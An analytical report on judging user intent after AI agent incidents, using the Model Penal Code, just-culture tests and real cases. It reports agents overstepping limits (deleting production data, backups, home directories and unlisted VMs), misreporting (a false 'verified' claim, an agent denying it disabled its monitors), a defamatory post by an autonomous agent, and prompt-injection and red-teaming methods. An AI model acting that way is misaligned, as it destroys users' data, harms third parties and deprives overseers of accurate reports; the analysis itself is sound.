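# Telling confused users from adversaries when an AI agent causes harm

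## What a reviewer of an agent incident has to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. An agent can delete a file or send a message itself, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice leaves a person to act on it. An incident occurs when the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. A reviewer then has to work out what the user intended, because employers, courts and the companies that host AI models may treat confused, careless and hostile users differently.

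Suppose an employee tells an agent to "clear out the old customer records". The agent lists the records it proposes to delete and asks for approval. The employee approves, and the agent deletes several thousand records of customers who still buy from the firm.

- **Version A.** The employee read the list and approved it in the belief that the agent was working on a test copy of the database.
- **Version B.** The employee approved the list without reading it.
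- **Version C.** The employee was about to join a competitor, saw that the records were live, and wanted the firm to lose them.

The instruction, the approval and the damage are identical in all three versions. Version A is an honest misunderstanding, in which the person has a false belief about the task, the agent or its effects that a reasonable person could share. Version B is careless delegation, in which the person does not want the harm but gives the agent power or freedom without the care the risk calls for. Version C is deliberate manipulation, in which someone steers the agent towards harm, usually while hiding that intent.

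### The parties and their records

The employee is the user, the person whose instructions the agent is following at the time. The firm is the operator because it set up the agent, gave it access to the database and keeps it running. The vendor hosts the model and holds logs linked to the firm's account. Someone who runs an agent at home on their own account is both the user and the operator.

These parties hold different pieces of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a vendor that logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call to its model, but cannot see the operator's tools or what the agent did in the outside world. The victim sees the damage but cannot tell which account was behind it. In 2026, an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack,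 while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected.

In the deleted-records case, the operator is also the victim, so the firm can compare its own database records with the vendor's. It can also use the agent's activity log, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define as a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs. A full log includes the user's prompts, the web pages and files the agent read, the model's reasoning text, and the agent's actions. Companies differ in how much of this they keep. Without any of it, even basic facts are lost. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a criminal-law analysis, considers a case where nobody can identify the user or find the chat logs, and concludes that it is then very unclear whether the agent followed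 the user's wishes or departed from them. But even a complete log of the deletion would not record what the employee believed.

### How the harm came about

Ezell and colleagues offer the most developed method for tracing the causes of an agent incident. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where "human factors" methods treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip. For agents the chain has three parts:

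- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods that shaped it, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes material between the model and its tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it met.
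- *Cognitive errors* are breakdowns in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. They sit closest to the harm and arise from the system and the context. The term describes visible flaws in the agent's behaviour and implies no human-like mind.

The method gives useful results when applied to the deletion. The scaffolding let a single approval cover thousands of records (a system factor). The word "old" had no date attached, and the agent had permission to delete from the live database, which the task may not have needed (contextual factors). The agent mistook long-standing customers for former ones (an error of understanding). An engineer could act on each of these findings the same afternoon, but they are all equally true of versions A, B and C.

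The scheme leaves out the user's state of mind. Its "cognitive" errors are the agent's, and the human appears mainly in the task definition, as the source of vague or conflicting instructions. When Ezell and colleagues match types of evidence to types of cause, they mark user prompts as informative only about contextual factors. Their appendix lists more than forty possible factors, and the closest to the user's intentions is the agent's misinterpretation of them. The omission is sensible if the aim is to prevent a repeat, since a tighter permission would have limited the damage in all three versions. But the scheme doesn't help an employer decide whether to apologise to the employee, retrain them or call the police.

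Other schemes do sort incidents by intent, but coarsely. Chocron and colleagues divide operators into benign and malicious, and count anyone who did not seek the harmful outcome as benign, so versions A and B fall into the same category. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorts incidents from a public database into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional, but concedes that intentionality is a spectrum with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. Placing developers and deployers on that spectrum requires knowing about their internal decisions, which outsiders seldom do, so Hoffmann presumes that borderline harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That rule is reasonable for counting incidents, but if a firm applied it to its own staff, it would record version C as an accident whenever the employee had kept quiet about the new job.

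### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law makes finer distinctions. The *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template statute that most American states have adopted or drawn on heavily, defines four kinds of culpability. Conduct with no fault at all ranks below all four.

| Rung | State of mind about the harm | In the deleted-records example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it was the person's conscious object | Version C |
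| Knowledge | The person was aware that it was practically certain | An employee who only wants to free up disk space, but has seen that live customers are on the list |
| Recklessness | The person was aware of a serious risk and went ahead without good reason | Version B, if it crossed the employee's mind that live records might be on the list |
| Negligence | The person failed to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Version B, if the thought never arose |
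| No fault | The person neither knew of the risk nor should have known | Version A, if the belief in a test copy was reasonable |

Careless delegation thus covers two levels of culpability, which differ in whether the employee thought of the risk before clicking. Version A can also become a case of negligence if the words "live database" were at the top of the screen, because the employee's belief was sincere but a reasonable person would not have shared it. None of the three cases fits an employee who knew the loss would happen but only wanted disk space. "Manipulation" is wrong because the employee did not want the loss, and "careless" is too mild because the employee foresaw it. A reviewer does better to record such a case separately than to force it into either category.

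Under the *Model Penal Code*, both recklessness and negligence require a "gross deviation" from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person. An ordinary lapse at work may not meet that standard, but an employer could still consider it careless delegation.

Three further rules in the Code carry over well to agents. First, state of mind is assessed separately for each element of an offence. In all three versions the employee meant to delete records, so finding that they intended the deletion doesn't distinguish the versions. They differ in whether the employee knew the records were live and whether they wanted the firm to lose data. Second, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A careless belief that the records were a test copy would defeat a charge that requires purpose, but not one that requires negligence. Third, the Code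 covers wilful blindness, which is avoiding a fact one suspects in order to be able to deny knowing it. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. An employee who left the list unread because they strongly suspected what was on it would therefore count as knowing, which is a more culpable state of mind than in version B.

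Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether people can use this ladder, with a design much like versions A to C. They wrote thirty short stories in which a man named John causes harm, and gave each story five variants. Only the middle sentence, which conveyed John's state of mind, changed between variants. Participants reliably told purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart, even without legal definitions, but they did not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct. Nine criminal-law professors who sorted the stories beforehand chose the intended category 84% of the time, or above 90% without one outlier. A later article in the same line of work, *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), identifies recklessness as particularly hard for ordinary people to categorise.

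Those participants had an advantage that no reviewer has, because they were told what John was thinking. *Modeling guilty minds*, a more recent preprint, removed that advantage. Its 212 participants read accounts of a person carrying contraband and had to infer from the circumstances whether that person was blameless, negligent, reckless or knowing. They treated knowledge as different in kind from recklessness, and even rated the situation as less risky when they judged the person to be knowing. This partly answers the earlier result, though it shows only that people distinguish the two states, not that they do so correctly. The study also found that an offer of payment to the carrier pushed judgements towards the more culpable mental states, independently of the other circumstances. The new job in version C may well affect a reviewer's judgement in the same way, even if it had nothing to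 do with the deletion.

### Four questions that reviews merge

To place someone on the ladder, a reviewer has to answer four separate questions: who caused the harm, what they knew, what they wanted, and what they should have known. Legal theory has long separated causation from fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a causal link to harm, a wrongful mental state or negligent failure, and the breach of a duty as three elements, none of which can be reduced to the others. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, strict liability requires only that a person's actions led to the harm, while culpability requires a guilty mind and can exist even when no harm followed.

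An old English case that Krook retells shows the separation clearly. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife performed the fatal act, but she didn't know the apple was poisoned, had no reason to suspect it and didn't want the child to die. The court convicted Saunders, although he hadn't given the child the apple himself.

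The employee, the agent's misreading and the firm's generous permissions all contributed to the deletion, and that answer on causation stays the same throughout. What the employee knew and wanted at the time are questions of fact, but what they should have known is a judgement against a standard, which depends on the screen they saw, the training they had received and the warnings the firm had issued. That standard also changes over time. Krook argues that negligence is hard to apply to users while agents behave unpredictably, and will become easier to apply as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

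Reviewers usually merge these questions when they use evidence for one to answer another. The employee's name on the approval shows that they helped to cause the loss, but a report that says they "authorised the deletion of live records" also implies that they knew the records were live. A warning banner is good evidence of what the employee should have known, but much weaker evidence that they read it. A signed contract with a competitor suggests a reason to want the loss, but someone with a new job can mistake a live database for a copy as easily as anyone else.

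### The agent's error and the stranger's hand

Inferring a user's intent from the damage assumes that the agent did roughly what the user asked. The reviewer has to check that assumption first, since agents sometimes overstep harmless instructions. In April 2026, the developer Jer Crane gave a coding agent a routine job in a staging environment, separate from the live system. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) recounts that the agent hit a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The scale of that loss is evidence about the agent and its permissions, not about what Crane wanted.

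An agent's error does not always clear the user of blame, though. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database, which held years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the agent unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Both the agent's mistake and his over-reliance contributed to the loss, so a reviewer would still have to decide whether he should have guarded against the mistake.

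A third party may also have interfered. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. In the deleted-records example, a line of text hidden in one customer's file could likewise have widened the deletion. The employee would then be a deceived user, a well-meaning person through whom someone else causes the harm. A reviewer who looked only at what the employee typed and approved would find exactly what is in versions A, B and C, so the review has to cover everything the agent read.

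A guilty user can also use both checks as cover. The employee in version C could correctly point out that the agent misread the word "old", but might have chosen a vague word to have that excuse. Krook suggests that a criminal user escapes liability when the agent commits an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw. The employee could not use that argument, because the agent's mistake caused the loss they were hoping for.

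## Honest misunderstanding

The employee in version A approved the deletion believing that the agent was working on a test copy. This is an honest misunderstanding because it meets all three required conditions: the employee's belief was false, the employee did not want the harm, and a reasonable person could have believed the same thing. An employee who tries to wipe the live database but wipes the test copy by accident also holds a false belief, but wanted the harm. An employee who overlooks a "live database" banner meets the first two conditions but not the third.

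The false belief also has to explain the harm. If the employee would have approved the deletion even knowing that the records were live, the mistake about the copy does not explain the harm.

### What users get wrong

Users who misunderstand an agent tend to be wrong about what it can reach, whether its actions can be undone, what the words of their request cover, or whether someone has already approved a step. Many of the examples below come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on press reports and users' own posts. These examples show what users later said they had believed, which is weaker evidence than anything they wrote beforehand.

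In the closest real match to version A, the user was wrong about what the agent could reach. In September 2026 a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, authorised it to repair what the user thought were isolated copies of some software. Part of the agent followed links out of the copies and deleted about 48,000 files from the live project in 103 seconds, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, which warns that nobody has independently verified the account. Two months earlier the engineer Bruno Lemos had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up step that emptied tables in the live database, because the test database's address setting pointed to the live one. Users can also wrongly think they have withdrawn an agent's access. Instinct, an AI personal assistant, reportedly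 summarised a user's emails after she had disconnected it from her Google account, because it had kept them.

Other users find out too late that an action is permanent. On 10 July 2026 the investor and startup founder Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's personal files, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex was doing a clean-up task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reviewing the work reportedly got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that deleted files from the home directory until Shumer stopped it. The command erases files outright instead of moving them to the Trash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

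Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the fault in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Programs find the home directory through a variable called HOME. The model tried to point this variable to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines an agent to part of the computer.

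Backups can give the same false sense of safety. When Jer Crane's company lost its database in April, a single command also deleted the backups stored with it. SOFX's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Entire Database in Nine Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and left car rental firms unable to see their reservations. A person with backups has good reason to think a deletion can be undone, unless the agent can also delete the backups.

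Some users expect the wording of a request to limit what the agent does. In January 2026 Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission for temporary Office files only. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts that it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and losing 700 gigabytes from across the drive. Both users said where the agent should work, and a human assistant would have stayed there, but only permission settings reliably confine an agent to a folder.

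Users can misunderstand approval in two ways. They may expect an agent to ask before it acts when it won't, as when Instinct reportedly sent an email from a venture capitalist's account without her approval. They may also approve more than they realise. Claude Code reportedly stored commands that developers had approved for reuse, including any passwords or keys inside them, in a settings file, which some developers then published with their code. Researchers found 31,088 distinct secrets in such files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 5,343 of them still worked. A mistake that common is some evidence that a reasonable person could make it, although widespread carelessness could also explain it.

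In nearly all these incidents, the user was also the victim. That makes the second condition easy to accept, since few people delete their own family photos on purpose. It is harder to accept in Version A because the employer suffered the loss.

### Unintentional insiders

Security researchers were classifying harmless intentions with harmful results long before agents existed. The CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), from Carnegie Mellon University, defines an unintentional insider threat in four parts:

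1. The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner.
2. They have, or once had, authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data.
3. They act, or fail to act, without malicious intent.
4. They unwittingly cause harm, or substantially raise the probability of serious future harm, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's resources.

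The team added the word "unwittingly" after its first version to stress that these people largely do not know or understand the impact of what they do. A footnote gives the example of a guard who doesn't check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The guard knowingly broke a rule but had no malicious intent and didn't know about the fire, so "unwittingly" has to refer to the harm.

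On that reading, the definition covers versions A and B and distinguishes both from sabotage. It also covers a developer whose working password is in a public settings file, even if nobody has used it yet, because the exposure has already raised the risk of serious harm.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, divides non-malicious insiders more finely. Negligent insiders know they are creating a risk and do not care. Mistaken insiders make genuine errors, which MITRE regards as understandable in people who have many tasks besides security. Outsmarted insiders fall for an adversary's new trick before anyone has trained them to spot it.

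MITRE thinks the security field overuses "negligent", tending to apply it to everyone who isn't malicious even though the word implies intent and blame. Organisations then impose measures suited to careless staff on people who were mistaken or tricked, which can make those people less vigilant.

"Negligent" means something different in law, however. MITRE's negligent insider is aware of the risk, which the *Model Penal Code* would treat as closer to recklessness. Someone who never noticed a risk they should have noticed is negligent under the Code but would probably count as mistaken for MITRE, whose category doesn't depend on whether a reasonable person could have made the same error. "Mistaken" is therefore broader than honest misunderstanding. It would include the employee who overlooked the banner, so a reviewer who uses MITRE's types must still decide whether the person took enough care.

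### The deceived user

MITRE's outsmarted insider is a deceived user, like a money mule who moves stolen money without knowing it. An adversary can deceive the user directly, for instance by posing as a colleague and asking for a favour. When the user has an agent, the adversary can also bypass the user and target the agent with a prompt injection.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a security analysis of a widely copied open-source agent, describes how planted instructions compete with the user's stated goal. Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an agent to list the unpaid invoices in the week's supplier emails. One email contains hidden text telling the agent to send the firm's price agreements to an outside address. The agent does both, and the clerk receives the list they asked for without noticing that the agreements were sent.

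The clerk wanted a list and never approved the transfer. They wrongly believed the agent would treat the emails only as material to read. The person who planted the text deliberately manipulated the agent, using the clerk's access. A reviewer should still find out who sent the email, since a dishonest clerk could have arranged it.

Whether the clerk's belief was reasonable depends partly on how well agents resist these attacks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.91 out of 1 for resisting known injections that arrive through searches and other tool calls, compared with 0.42 for an older model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. On attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, the score rose from 0.65 to 1.00. Trusting an agent with strangers' emails was therefore riskier with the older model. But these tests use known attacks, and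 MITRE's point about new tricks applies here too, because a clerk can hardly guard against a method that nobody has described yet.

### Harm from harmless requests

An agent can cause severe harm without an adversary. Li and colleagues call it "harmful misoperation" when an agent turns an ambiguous or incomplete goal into irreversible actions that the user never intended. A reviewer then has to separate the user's misunderstanding from the agent's misbehaviour. One way is to ask whether a competent human assistant with the same instruction, access and set-up would have caused the same damage. If so, the cause was what the user believed or how someone had set things up. This may be true of Bruno Lemos's loss, because a person who ran the project's tests could also have emptied the live database.

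In a contrasting case from OpenAI's system card, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them where it looked. A competent assistant would have asked the user, but the agent turned to machines 5, 6 and 7, killed active processes and forcibly removed working files. The user's only false belief was that the agent would keep to the list. A reviewer can record both that the agent's misbehaviour caused the harm and that the user honestly misunderstood how the agent would behave.

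Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched systematically for such misbehaviour in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs much as a person does. They call an agent's behaviour "unintended" when it departs from what the user wanted, arises from harmless instructions in a harmless setting, is unsafe, and is a concerted effort towards the harmful outcome rather than a slip. An agent that clicks Delete when it was trying to click Save doesn't count. The researchers look for signs of a concerted effort in the agent's written reasoning, where available, though they accept that this is an imperfect guide.

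The fourth condition would probably exclude Shumer's loss, since Sottiaux described the deletion as the model's "honest mistake", but it would include the virtual machines. That distinction matters to engineers, because better models should make fewer slips but may still misjudge what a user wants. It matters much less for judging the user, who expected a safe clean-up in both cases.

The researchers started from 66 harmless tasks. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task, and small changes to the instruction that would make them more likely. Other models rejected changes that were unrealistic or that directly asked for the harm. This left 361 starting points. An agent then carried out the reworded task while another model checked the result. If nothing harmful had happened, the system reworded the instruction and tried again, up to ten times. In one example,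 a request to set up a restricted account led an agent to enable password logins system-wide, which weakened security.

The table shows how often the search found a harmful result when GPT-5 did the rewording. The researchers ran Claude 4.5 Opus on a random sample of 120 starting points because of its cost.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
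| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Most of the harms had low or medium severity. High or critical harm occurred for roughly 9% to 15% of starting points, depending on the agent and the type of task. People checked a selection of the runs the system flagged as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

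Everyday use is much safer than these figures might suggest, because ordinary users don't search for wording that causes harm. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in repeated runs, and in most of the cases where they did elicit harm, they had to reword the task more than once. Other agents share the weakness, though. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed harmful wordings to seven other agents, each agent caused harm on between 35% and 54% of them in at least one of three tries. Vague clean-up requests were among the recurring triggers.

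Jones and colleagues give a reviewer reason to find it credible that a request made with no hidden motive preceded a disaster. But they also show that a patient search can find innocent-looking requests that cause damage. A dishonest user could run the same search, so harmless wording alone doesn't prove that a user is innocent.

Newer models still overstep. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents on internal coding jobs had disabled or weakened the systems that monitor them. One of them then denied it to the programmer. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, it would be unfair to infer from the result that the person who gave the instructions wanted the monitoring off.

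### Hard cases

**The agent's false report.** In another case from the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, when it had not. Suppose the researcher passes the draft on and a colleague relies on it in a decision that causes harm. The researcher believed the report and meant no harm, so the question is whether it was reasonable to trust it. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks, which counts against trusting a report unchecked when a check would be quick and the stakes are high. A user who asks the agent directly and receives a false answer has a stronger claim to have acted reasonably, because asking is a precaution. If there was no warning sign or obvious need for a further check, this is an honest misunderstanding. The log can prove what the agent told the user, but not that the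 user believed it.

**The novice who could have read the warning.** OpenAI published the system card on 9 July 2026, the day before Shumer lost his files, and acknowledged in it that the model could occasionally delete important data. Even when a warning was published, a reviewer should ask whether a reasonable person in the user's position would have read it, and whether reading it would have corrected the false belief. Few novices would look for practical advice in a long technical report.

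OpenAI's severity scale also favours the user. It defines level 3 as behaviour a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate" and would strongly object to, and one example is deleting cloud data without asking for approval. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux said the home-directory deletions were undesirable even when a user had deliberately turned the protections off.

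However, turning the protections off is a choice, and an experienced user should know roughly what they are for. Shumer, who invests in AI companies, acknowledged using full-access mode. A belief that would be an honest misunderstanding in a student could therefore be careless in a professional. What counts as reasonable can also change within weeks. Shumer's post about the loss drew millions of views, so later users had less excuse for running the same model unprotected. OpenAI patched the fault in August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), so trusting the agent with a clean-up became somewhat more reasonable again.

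Some requests have no definite meaning. A user who types "sort out my desktop" may have no view about which files should go. In that case, no reading of the request was mistaken, and the user had no false belief about what it covered. The harm may still be explained by another false belief, such as an assumption that the agent would ask before deleting anything valuable. If a reasonable person could have assumed the same, the case is still an honest misunderstanding.

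A reviewer can ask how the user would have replied if the agent had checked whether the request included the family photos. An immediate "of course not" suggests that the user took this limit for granted and so didn't state it. Jones and colleagues count such unstated limits as part of what the user intended, and fault agents for not preserving data by default. If the user never thought about what might be deleted, there was no misunderstanding, and the reviewer has to ask whether a careful person would have thought about it. Almost everyone will say "of course not" once the photos are gone, so earlier messages or a request for a preview are better evidence than the user's answer afterwards.

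The employee who asked for "old" customer records to be deleted may likewise have had no cut-off date in mind. Version A is an honest misunderstanding because of what the employee believed about the test copy, whatever "old" meant.

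## Careless delegation

In version B, the employee approved the deletion without reading the list. They may have assumed the list was fine, but relying on an unchecked assumption is unreasonable when checking takes minutes and the loss could be large. Before calling this careless delegation, a reviewer has to work out how much care the risk called for.

### How much care a risk calls for

Whether delegation was careless depends mainly on how much access the agent had, whether anyone could undo its actions, what warnings the person had seen, and whether anyone was watching. A student can reasonably leave an agent unsupervised while it renames lecture notes in a backed-up folder, but an employee can't reasonably do the same while one deletes records from a live customer database.

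American courts often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose reading the list would cost $15 of the employee's time and reliably reveal any live records, and losing those records would cost the firm $150,000. Reading the list is then worthwhile if the chance that it contains live records is above 15 ÷ 150,000, or one in 10,000. If the firm could restore everything from a backup for $1,500, the threshold would rise to one in 100. Access and reversibility therefore mostly affect L. A colleague watching the agent reduces P, and warnings affect what the employee should have thought P was. People don't do this calculation before clicking, but it shows why approving a list without reading it can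 be sensible in one system and careless in another.

### Negligent or reckless

Unlike the formula, the choice between negligence and recklessness depends on what the employee was thinking, specifically whether it ever occurred to them that there might be live records. A message to a colleague saying "hope there's nothing important in there" would show that it did, as would a copy of the employee's own client files exported a minute before the approval.

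Safety reviewers in aviation and healthcare make similar judgements. Many follow "just culture", in which an organisation tolerates ordinary errors but holds people responsible for reckless or malicious acts. The psychologist James Reason popularised two tests for telling these apart. In the foresight test, reviewers consider whether the person knowingly did something that an average worker would recognise as making a serious error more likely. In the substitution test, which Reason took from the human-factors specialist Neil Johnston, they consider whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances.

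In version B, the employee knew they hadn't read the list. Whether an average worker would have seen the danger depends on the workplace. If the firm's agents had only worked on test copies, approving the list unread might have seemed safe. If the agents regularly changed live data, the employee fails the foresight test. But failing it doesn't prove recklessness, because "knowingly" applies to the behaviour and not to the risk. Someone can knowingly skip the list without thinking about what might be on it.

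The firm can partly apply the substitution test by checking its logs for how long other employees spend on the same approval screen. If most approve long lists within seconds, a colleague would probably have done the same, and disciplining one person is unlikely to prevent the next deletion. If most open the list and scroll through it, the employee was unusually careless.

But a common habit can still be a bad one. In a 1932 case, tugboat owners argued that hardly any tugs carried radios that could receive storm warnings. Judge Hand's court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. If everyone at the firm approves lists unread, the habit is still unreasonable, though much of the responsibility moves to the firm.

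### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), reproduces that person's statement and the agent's personality file.

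The operator, who was also the user, called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, and schedule its own reminders to check for replies. They also told it to blog often so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. Their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

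The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it "you should act more professional" and, by their account, nothing else. They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and by the time he published their statement, the agent's GitHub account was no longer active.

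The agent, Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, which stores an agent's personality in a plain-English file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file described it as "a scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AIs who tried to "bully or intimidate" it, and champion free speech. Under "The Only Real Rule", the agent was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

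Even if the operator's statement is true, this was careless delegation. The agent could publish publicly, nobody reviewed its posts, and the operator had told it to stop asking. By the time a post is taken down, people will have read it. The operator can more plausibly claim to have had no warning, because Shambaugh himself describes the attack as the first of its kind. A reasonable person might not have predicted a researched attack on a named individual, but would have predicted that an argumentative agent with its own blog might eventually insult someone.

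There is also some evidence of recklessness. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect their personal data, so they had evidently considered what it might do to them. This is weak evidence that they also considered what it might do to others, because people often copy such a set-up from a guide. The case for recklessness is stronger after the agent reported the reaction, since the operator then knew that its posts were causing trouble and still let the agent run.

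### Whether the evidence separates carelessness from design

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | The code change, attack and apology came within one 59-hour stretch of activity. The posts appeared too quickly for manual research and contained obvious fabrications. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else. |
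| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and may have invented the personality file. They waited six days to come forward and gave a half-hearted apology. |
| A person wrote the post while posing as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before. One study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. |

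Shambaugh divides the first explanation in two. Either the operator wrote a combative personality file, or the agent made the file more combative through its own edits. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote some of the lines, while others read like AI writing. He thinks the truth is a mix of the two.

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Much of Shambaugh's best evidence concerns who wrote the posts. Their speed, fabrications and style all suggest a machine. The punctuation fits too, since the operator's statement has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it hardly affects the possibility that the operator told the agent to write about Shambaugh. If the operator had typed "write a post about this guy", the agent would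 have worked just as fast and in the same style.

The evidence that bears on whether the operator ordered the attack is weaker. The agent wrote on GitHub that it received corrective guidance only after the incident, but the operator controlled the agent and could have influenced what it wrote. The apology and the lack of further attacks are evidence against a trolling campaign, but they also fit an operator who ordered one attack and then changed their mind. Shambaugh thinks the post staying up after the apology suggests that no operator was present, but the operator admits to sending at least one message about the reaction. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral. This would give the operator a motive if they launched it, but Shambaugh suspects opportunists did.

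Even the operator's denial is unclear. The published text includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between two statements about what the operator did not do. The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", but a reviewer should ask them.

The 75% covers operators who meant to cause harm as well as careless ones. Someone who wanted a public fight could have written a combative file, connected the agent to a blog and waited. The agent would have acted without further instruction, so the case would fall under Shambaugh's first explanation despite the operator's intent. The ban on being "an asshole" is slight evidence against this, but someone planning to deny everything might also have included it.

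Careless delegation is also hard to distinguish from the second explanation. If the operator wrote "you respond, dont ask me" in reply to the news that Shambaugh had rejected the code, the operator was in a sense approving the response in advance, without knowing what the agent would write.

The operator's timestamped messages and the file's timestamped edit history would settle much of this, but Shambaugh had only the public record. Vendors may hold some of the messages, but the operator had switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator's admissions are enough to establish carelessness. The evidence suggests that the operator did not order an attack, but it reveals very little about whether the operator had hoped for a fight.

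### How well people sort mental states

Whoever reviews such a case then has to choose a level of culpability, and experiments suggest that people choose inconsistently among the middle levels. Shen and colleagues gave participants the legal definitions and stories that stated what the main character was thinking. Participants correctly identified 78% of purposeful cases and 88% of blameless ones, but only 50% of knowing, 40% of reckless and 48% of negligent cases. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. In a separate experiment, participants without the definitions chose how severely to punish the character. They punished knowing and reckless conduct significantly differently in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless version more.

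*The Language of Mens Rea* tested more than 1,600 additional participants and found that they still had trouble telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct, even with clearer wording.

*Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gave participants only the circumstances, which is closer to a reviewer's task. In one story, John drives across the Mexican border with a bag that turns out to contain cocaine. In the version that suggests awareness of a risk, his uncle, who associates with drug dealers, pays him $100 to carry the bag and says with a wink that "it's just coffee". In the version that suggests negligence, the uncle hands him a gift-wrapped box and calls it a birthday present. The table shows how participants classified John's state of mind across nine such stories.

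| What the story suggested | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear knowledge | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Awareness of a risk | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Careless unawareness | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| No fault | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

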